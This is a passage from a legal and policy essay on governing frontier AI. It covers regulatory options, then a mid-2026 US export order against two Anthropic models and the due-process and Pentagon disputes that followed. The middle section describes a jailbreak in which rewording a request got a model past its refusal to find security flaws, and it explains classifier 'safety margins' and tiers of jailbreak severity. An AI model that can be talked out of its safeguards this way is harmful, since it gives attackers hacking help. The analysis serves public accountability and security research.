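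Huq concludes that law and politics work best together. Laws do not enforce themselves, so they need political support, while political opponents need legal tools such as disclosure requirements and control of the budget. Congress blocked President Obama's plan to empty Guantánamo, for example, by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on transferring detainees. Opponents can also accuse a president of breaking the law, which is a stronger accusation than choosing badly. Kleinerman (2011), reviewing the book in *The Executive Unbound*, adds that the president's opponents would lose their most potent weapon if everybody came to regard law as insignificant.

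Samples points out that presidents sought congressional approval for all three major American wars between the end of the Cold War and the book's publication, which suggests that the law on war powers had some force. But they also began several smaller wars without approval or clear public support, and suffered no political harm. An AI company would be unwise to rely on either law or politics alone.

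### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, accept much of the case against early rules but do not want to leave everything to the president's judgement. Under their proposal, which they call "radical optionality", governments would avoid most substantive regulation for now and spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well. The proposal depends on four assumptions:

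1. AI may bring changes as great as those of the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the necessary institutions takes years.

The new powers would mostly be for obtaining information. Developers would report sensitive findings to the government in confidence and publish the rest. Auditors would later check whether each company's safety policies were adequate and whether it was following them. Employees could report serious dangers without fear of dismissal, even if nobody had broken a law.

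Winter and Bullock expect this to burden companies very little. They estimate that a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. They think auditing would be a larger burden, but still a modest one.

Government would also need people who could understand what it received. The essay calls for better pay, faster hiring and perhaps a "reserve corps" of private experts officials could call on in an emergency. It would establish CAISI, the government's testing centre, in law and give it more money and a wider role. Britain's equivalent gets roughly ten times CAISI's funding. The government would also publish voluntary security standards to help developers protect their models from theft, because delaying a release achieves little if a foreign government already has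 a copy.

Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being useless, the other 5 per cent would justify the cost many times over, given what is at stake. But this reasoning supports almost any measure with a small chance of helping, so it is not much use for choosing between such measures.

They would defer most substantive rules because they expect early rules to be wrong and hard to remove, and later ones to benefit from years of reports and tests. They also think an unprepared government is likely to overreact when it finally sees a danger. In a later summary, Bullock (2026) suggests that companies also have an interest in the government being prepared, since they might prefer competent, targeted regulation if the public suddenly demanded action.

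The proposal leaves out any large expansion of emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. Winter and Bullock base this partly on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They say the government appears to be misusing powers designed for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they acknowledge that in a real emergency one might want the executive to be able to do the same things quickly.

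Some libertarians will object that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that powers to collect information are hard to abuse, and that Congress and the White House should supervise the agencies that hold them. However, White House supervision offers little reassurance if the White House itself is behind the abuse.

A harder problem is deciding when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock would regulate once a risk was clearly intolerable, but they do not specify what evidence would establish this or who would judge it. If a danger appeared suddenly, the president would probably decide alone, using whatever old powers were available. The "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock suggest could help, because they take effect only when a specified event occurs. Congress could, for example, enact a duty now that would begin when any model first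 reached a certain score on a hacking test.

### Forms between rules and discretion

Governments can also use principle-based regulation, which sets standards that fix only the aim, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and leave the means open. Schuett and colleagues favour starting this way, partly because they think regulators can assess a company's safety argument more easily than they can write detailed instructions. They would specify from the start what information developers must report, but would keep requirements on screening training data general because researchers do not yet understand all the ways data can make a model dangerous.

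The principles may not later become specific rules as expected, since officials may like having flexibility and companies may fear what a precise rule would require. American nuclear regulation moved the other way, from concrete rules to a more principle-based approach. A statute could require the regulator to review each principle every two years and either write a rule or explain why it still could not.

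Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, has advocated management-based regulation for AI. As Bullock describes it, companies would have to take measures against risk but have broad discretion over which measures and how to carry them out. The law might require a developer to look for hacking risks, write a plan to address them, follow it and keep records. The developer could then choose whether to filter users' requests, limit who may use the model or remove its hacking skills in training.

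Management requirements govern a developer's process, whereas principle-based regulation governs the result, though some scholars treat the two as the same. A developer could therefore follow an excellent process and still release a dangerous model. The developer benefits from knowing before release whether it has written the required plan and followed it. The regulator must still be able to reject a weak plan, or companies will write plans that they can satisfy without effort.

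Continuous supervision leaves more to officials. The law fixes which companies they supervise, what information they may demand and what they can order a company to do, but the supervisors decide what to ask, when to investigate further and how to respond. Regulators already supervise banks and nuclear plants this way. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Bank supervisors read daily and weekly reports, meet managers regularly and focus first on whether the bank manages its own risks well.

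Peter Wills has proposed a similar system for frontier AI, in which supervisors could prohibit, delay, modify or reverse a release. Continuous access could matter even more before release. A company may use a powerful model internally for months, and a test on launch day would come too late if somebody stole the model or it caused harm during that time. Supervision on this scale is expensive, but only a few companies train frontier models.

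Supervision also has serious weaknesses. Bank supervisors can judge a bank against established measures of financial risk, but AI has no agreed measure of safety, so an AI company would find it harder to show that a supervisor was being unreasonable. Supervisors promise confidentiality to encourage companies to be frank, so outsiders can't easily tell whether supervisors are too lenient or too harsh. Supervisors may also come to share the views of the company staff they meet every week, or hope to work for the company themselves.

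Wills suggests rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they have supervised, and having other organisations review their work. Rotation and waiting periods mainly guard against supervisors becoming too friendly with the companies they oversee. They would do little to stop a president from telling supervisors to treat a particular company harshly.

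## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two Anthropic models that customers were already using. This is the clearest American example so far of discretionary oversight. Anthropic shut both models down within hours. The department withdrew the restriction after 18 days, without publishing a test that the models had first failed and later passed.

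### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company put strong safeguards on Fable 5 and offered it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

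On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its own researchers had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. An official said the administration then spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and offered no details of the "national security threat".

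At 5.21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account.

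The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that people can open an account without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location.

### How the department lifted the controls

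Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, dropping the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies benefited, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick could change the list of organisations "at any time".

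The exemption covered only Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, so that model came back first. This sequence is understandable because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post on X in which Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". However, no federal statute requires a developer to obtain approval for a model.

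The law firm Spencer Fane examined the withdrawal letter. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made:

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported jailbreak, and said it did so in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to warn it quickly of serious jailbreaks. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

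Some of this was work Anthropic was already doing, and the company did not specify which promises the government had demanded. Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms remain undisclosed. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but customers cannot judge how likely a breach is without knowing the terms.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

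David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the administration's case on X the day after the order. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He also said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that the government acted "reluctantly" and would like to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes his claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

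Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order. It wrote that the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model the company tested could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several older Claude models.

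Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she found that Fable 5 had refused to look for security problems in some faulty code but repaired it when the researchers reworded the request. The researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts by hand. An attacker could use the same process to find flaws, but Moussouris thought it was essential for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that called for an end to the controls and argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good at these tasks".

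This evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak produced. It does not fully answer the government's worry, which seems to have been about the abilities that the safeguards restricted. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Breaking a weaker model's safeguards exposes, at worst, that model's abilities, while a better way past Fable 5's safeguards might expose the full abilities of Mythos.

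Anthropic replied that it had planned for minor failures. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets only into this margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, the government's specialists thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

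Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defence, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

The two sides disagree less about Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the models than about whether it had a fair chance to fix the problem. Anthropic kept the models available until the letter arrived, and it openly argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. Anthropic's source complained that the 1 pm call included no details, though the company's executives evidently knew about the Amazon finding by the time they discussed the export controls with officials, because they told them the finding was relatively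 simple.

Several important facts remain unknown:

- **Other evidence.** Officials may have known more than the Amazon report revealed. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak, but the claim comes from anonymous sources.
- **Amazon's part.** It is unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5 or when it first told Anthropic what it had found. Nor is it clear what the other companies told officials.
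- **The reason for the order.** Sacks wanted Anthropic to patch the jailbreak. But an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could not have done for it.

### The legal mechanism

The department built the order from several pieces of export law:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.
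2. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, which is part of that Act, tells the Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies. It allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that they need a licence.
3. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will help military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries.
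4. An is-informed letter tells one company about such a requirement, which takes effect at once and without public consultation.
5. The deemed-export rule extends the requirement to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a German engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Germany. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

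Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the department had often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, sometimes before it announced wider restrictions. Those letters concerned named buyers, while Lutnick's covered every foreign national in the world.

Under section 4817, the Secretary controls technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. The text applies interim controls to technology already "identified", so the more natural reading is that they fill the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a full regulation, though the word "interim" might suggest that the Secretary can act while the process is still under way. Unless the government had already identified models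 like these, the department appears to have used the interim power without first completing the required process.

The section also bars the Secretary from controlling material protected by a separate law on emergency economic powers, which shields "informational materials" such as publications. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the export regulations lack this limit, but section 4817 applies it to any control made under that section. Whether a chatbot's answers are informational materials is an open question.

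Section 744.22(b) requires no consultation with other agencies, which makes it a better basis for a sudden letter. However, its purpose is narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a military-intelligence end use as developing, operating or repairing certain military items in support of an armed service's intelligence organisation. Licence applications under the section also face a presumption of denial, which would apply even if Anthropic sought permission to serve a hospital in Canada.

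The department could reply that a ban limited to Russia would achieve little because spies lie about who they are, and a Russian officer might open an account under a Canadian name. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of military-intelligence use some factual basis, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use this power against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

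### Whether remote use is an export

A foreign customer who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt to a server and gets back an answer, but never receives a copy of the model. If providing this access is not an export, most of the order had no legal basis, however dangerous the model was.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the authority "plausible" and separates three things the department might be controlling. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers, so controlling them would restrict some foreign employees and hardly any customers. Dangerous answers fit export law less well, and mere access to the model fits it least.

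BIS had considered remote computing three times, and each opinion favours Anthropic:

- In 2009 BIS considered companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that this service was not subject to the regulations, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask customers their nationality either.
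- In 2011 BIS considered cloud companies that employ foreign technicians. A slide presentation by Burns (2013) gives the gist of the opinion: the foreign staff created no problem because the cloud provider was not an exporter.
- In 2014 BIS considered customers who use a program online without downloading it. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), it found no export of software, even when a foreign government was using encryption software that BIS controlled.

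These opinions are not conclusive. BIS based the 2009 opinion on the facts in the request. The customers in that case brought their own data and the provider could not see what they were running, whereas a chatbot's provider supplies the answer as well as the computer. In 2014 BIS added that there "may be export of technology" even though there was no export of software.

The department's best argument relies on the regulations' definition of technology as information required to develop, produce or use other items. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a hacking tool that export law controls, the answer itself might be technology, and sending it abroad might be an export. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such answers. But this argument would justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking everything else, the department would need to show that Anthropic's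 safeguards could not separate those answers from the rest, so the legal question depends on the dispute about the jailbreak.

Harvard Law Review doubts this argument can justify the order. Lutnick restricted the two models rather than particular answers, and he did not name any controlled item that the answers would help produce. BIS also explained in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it.

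The department might instead point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies copy its models' abilities this way. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the human-readable source code. If the possibility of slow and difficult copying does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot one.

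Congress seemed to think that BIS lacked the power to regulate foreign access to controlled items over a network. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Act was still a bill on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it.

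The vote is evidence of how legislators understood the law, but it does not settle what Congress enacted in 2018, because a legislature can pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law as well as to create a new power. Members were mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips. Another supporter, Gabe Amo, made the weaker claim that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

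On balance, the department had a strong claim to control the weights, an arguable claim to control some dangerous answers, and a weak claim to control all foreign use of the models. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) and requested answers by 26 June. They wanted to know what tests supported the order, whether the department had applied the same standard to other models, and who would decide when Anthropic could restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the process for interagency work and public notice in section 4817, though they cited the wrong paragraph.

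Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter.

Kessler's answer makes sense for section 744.22(b) but makes less sense for section 4817, which relies on an interagency process to identify the technology. Skipping the review also removed a practical safeguard, because officials at other agencies might have asked whether the jailbreak worked on other models, or pointed out that Anthropic would have to cut off American users too.

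Kessler, asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were CAISI's job, not BIS's. His answer leaves unclear what CAISI had concluded about the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter, less than a day after Amazon first contacted officials.

Members of both parties at the hearing questioned how BIS operated. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases. In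 early August, five Democratic senators were still asking for the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026).

### How the order scores as lawful government

The order fails the test of publicity. The public could read the confidential letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The lack of a published standard was a more serious problem. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), observed that the order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". Officials could have announced a threshold without revealing their evidence.

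Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. It would probably score high on the last, because it needed only a change of wording and the press described it within days. A published scale would therefore still have to specify how to weigh the scores against each other.

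The order only partly met the standard that rules should be prospective. It was not retrospective in the strict sense, because Lutnick restricted future access and did not punish Anthropic for the three days in which foreigners had used the models. But it came after Anthropic had spent the money and launched the product, and the company could not have foreseen it from anything the government had published. If anything, President Trump's order of 2 June suggested that no such restriction was coming, because it expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

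The order also appears to lack generality, since it named two models from one company. The government's best defence is that it was applying a general principle to the only models that qualified. The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request. But officials described this principle to a reporter and did not publish it. The principle also fits badly with the jailbreak as the reason for the order, because much weaker models could produce the same results.

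Anthropic's history with the administration makes the lack of a general rule harder to excuse, although it does not prove that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military and surveillance uses of its models. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. According to Kahn, an unnamed source suggested to Axios that Anthropic had annoyed the White House by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

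Anthropic might also have objected to a general rule if Congress had kept the standard behind this order. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process, but it also said this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied it to everyone.

Legality is the least certain of the four. The department cited real legal powers and had a reasonable argument for part of what it did, but it stretched those powers to cover ordinary use of a chatbot and apparently skipped the process that section 4817 requires. It could have made a clearer claim by using BIS's published control list. Mayer Brown points out that the list has a temporary category for newly sensitive items, where BIS could describe the technical features that concern it. Developers could then check their models against the list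 before releasing them.

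## What notice, evidence and court review a developer is owed

A developer that receives an order like Lutnick's can ask a court to decide whether the department had the power to issue it and whether officials followed a fair procedure. Complaints about procedure rest mainly on the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and which covers corporations as well as people. The clause may require officials to give their reasons and hear the developer before they withdraw a dangerous model, but it would not stop them from withdrawing it.

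Anthropic has tested this protection in court over a different sanction. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from defence work as a "supply chain risk". One federal court held in August that this was unlawful retaliation and denied the company due process. In September another court upheld a parallel decision the Pentagon had made the same day as the first, under a different statute.

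### What counts as a protected interest

The clause protects what a company already has a legal claim to, such as its equipment, its contracts or a licence that officials can revoke only for stated reasons, but not the hope of future sales. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The Commerce Department could cite that case to argue that the June order took nothing that belonged to Anthropic. The company could answer that it also had contracts with American customers, and that the order left it no practical way to keep serving them.

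A company can also have a protected interest in its reputation, but only if the government both damages that reputation and takes away some legal right or benefit. Judges call this the "stigma-plus" doctrine. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling for Anthropic, gives two examples. In 1971 the Supreme Court found a protected interest where a law let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found one where the Pentagon had publicly listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". The listing hurt Hesai's reputation and disqualified it from some government contracts.

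The supply-chain label fits this doctrine well. Lutnick's letter fits it less well, because the department kept the letter confidential and did not bar Anthropic from government work. Anthropic would probably do better to rely on its contracts if it challenged the June order.

### Short notice under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Once a company has shown a protected interest, the court decides how much procedure it was owed. The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

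1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure would produce a wrong decision, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the extra safeguards.

Eldridge lost. He had been able to respond in writing beforehand and could have a full hearing later, and the Court thought medical reports made mistakes fairly unlikely.

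The test resembles a rough calculation. An extra safeguard is worthwhile if

(q₀ − q₁) × L > B + D,

where q₀ and q₁ are the chances of wrongly withdrawing a model without and with the safeguard, L is the loss from a wrongful withdrawal, B is the cost of the safeguard and D is the expected harm from waiting. Suppose a wrongful withdrawal costs 50 million dollars, and one day of discussion would cut the chance of a mistake from 30 to 10 per cent. The discussion is then worth 10 million dollars. If it costs almost nothing but the delay carries a 1 per cent chance of a hacking attack that does 500 million dollars of damage, D is 5 million and the developer should get its day. If the chance of an attack is 3 per cent, D is 15 million and officials should act first. Judges do not really do this calculation, but it shows why so much depends on whether the danger is urgent.

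Lutnick's letter took effect immediately and did not explain why the restrictions were needed. The private interest was plainly large. The risk of error was also considerable, because officials relied on a technical finding whose importance depended on whether other models could do the same things. Anthropic could have compared the models quickly if officials had asked.

The third factor is harder to judge from outside. If attackers were about to use the jailbreak, even a day's delay might have been dangerous. But by the administration's own account, officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. They could have sent their evidence at the start.

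The government could reply that the telephone calls were a hearing, since Anthropic's executives knew about the Amazon finding and argued that it was minor. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court accepted that an informal conversation with a school official could satisfy due process before a short suspension, but it also required the school to tell the pupil what evidence it had. If officials never told Anthropic what worried them, the calls would not meet even that standard.

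### *Ralls* and unclassified evidence

*Ralls v. CFIUS*, a 2014 D.C. Circuit decision, limits when officials can refuse to explain a national-security decision by saying, as they often do, that an explanation would reveal secrets. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, in and near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, told Ralls to stop construction. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects.

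Ralls could submit evidence to the committee, but nobody told it what evidence the committee had. The court held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. It said that before the president issued the order, officials should have told Ralls what they intended to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to rebut it. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court held that it did not clearly bar challenges to the procedure.

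The ruling did not entitle Ralls to classified evidence, and the judges did not question the president's view of the danger. A company can therefore win a case like *Ralls* and still receive a file that omits the most important evidence.

Much of the evidence behind the June order was probably unclassified, since it came from Amazon's researchers. Under *Ralls*, the department should have shown Anthropic that part and considered its reply, unless it had good reason to act sooner. The Northern District of California cites *Hesai* and earlier cases about terrorist organisations for the same requirement. In those cases, officials who wanted to skip advance notice had to show a specific need to act quickly, and citing national security in general was not enough. The classic example is freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, since a warning would give the group time to move it.

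### What the export-control statute takes away

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) gives companies further protection against most federal agencies. It requires public comment on most new regulations and lets a court set aside an agency's decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", exceeds the agency's powers or skips a required step. Judges generally check whether the evidence the agency had at the time supports the explanation it gave.

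Almost none of this applies to export controls. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on rule-making, hearings and court review, though Congress kept a hearing for civil penalties. Anthropic could therefore have demanded a formal hearing if it had defied Lutnick's letter and the department had tried to fine it, but it had no such right because it obeyed at once.

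A developer can still bring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must say so very clearly if it wants to keep such claims out of court. A developer can also argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers, which lawyers call an *ultra vires* claim, but such a claim is much harder to win than an ordinary APA case.

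*Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it can be to challenge a government restriction in court. The Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile company on a list of restricted businesses over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, holding that it could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and instead had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and specific prohibition.

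The legal objections to the June order do not all suit this test:

- **Remote use.** The department's claim that using a chatbot from abroad is an export looks weak, but a debatable reading of a statute is not a plain violation.
- **Informational materials.** The limit on controlling these is a specific prohibition, so it fits the test better. A challenger would still have to show that a chatbot's answers clearly fall within it.
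- **The skipped process.** Section 4817 requires an interagency process, but the department also relied on a regulation that does not.

The department might therefore lose on one or more of these points in an ordinary APA case and still win under the harder test.

### Legion LegalTech's challenge

The first known lawsuit over the June order came from a customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, which filed in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion was building Fable 5 into software that drafts and manages legal cases, and it employed developers in Canada. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and accused the government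 of exceeding its authority under the export-control statute.

Legion had to link its loss to the government because Anthropic had cut it off. Legion alleged in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat of enforcement. That helps to show that the government caused the loss, but customers have weaker claims to a hearing than the company that received the order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's approval, because the harm to them was indirect. A customer would therefore do better to challenge the department's statutory power.

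Mayer Brown described the suit as pending on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the controls. Accounts from June mention no ruling, and it is unclear how the case ended. After the withdrawal, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back on it for the same reasons. Legion could make a similar argument, since Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

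### The Pentagon contract dispute

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce those terms.

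In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract clause permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

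Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his post would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to write advertisements.

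The formal decisions of 3 March were narrower than Hegseth's post. Government lawyers later accepted that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They also conceded that no statute supported the ban in the post. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

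The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts:

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who might sabotage the system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Suspended the measures, 26 March | Left the exclusion in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

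### Whether Anthropic was a security risk

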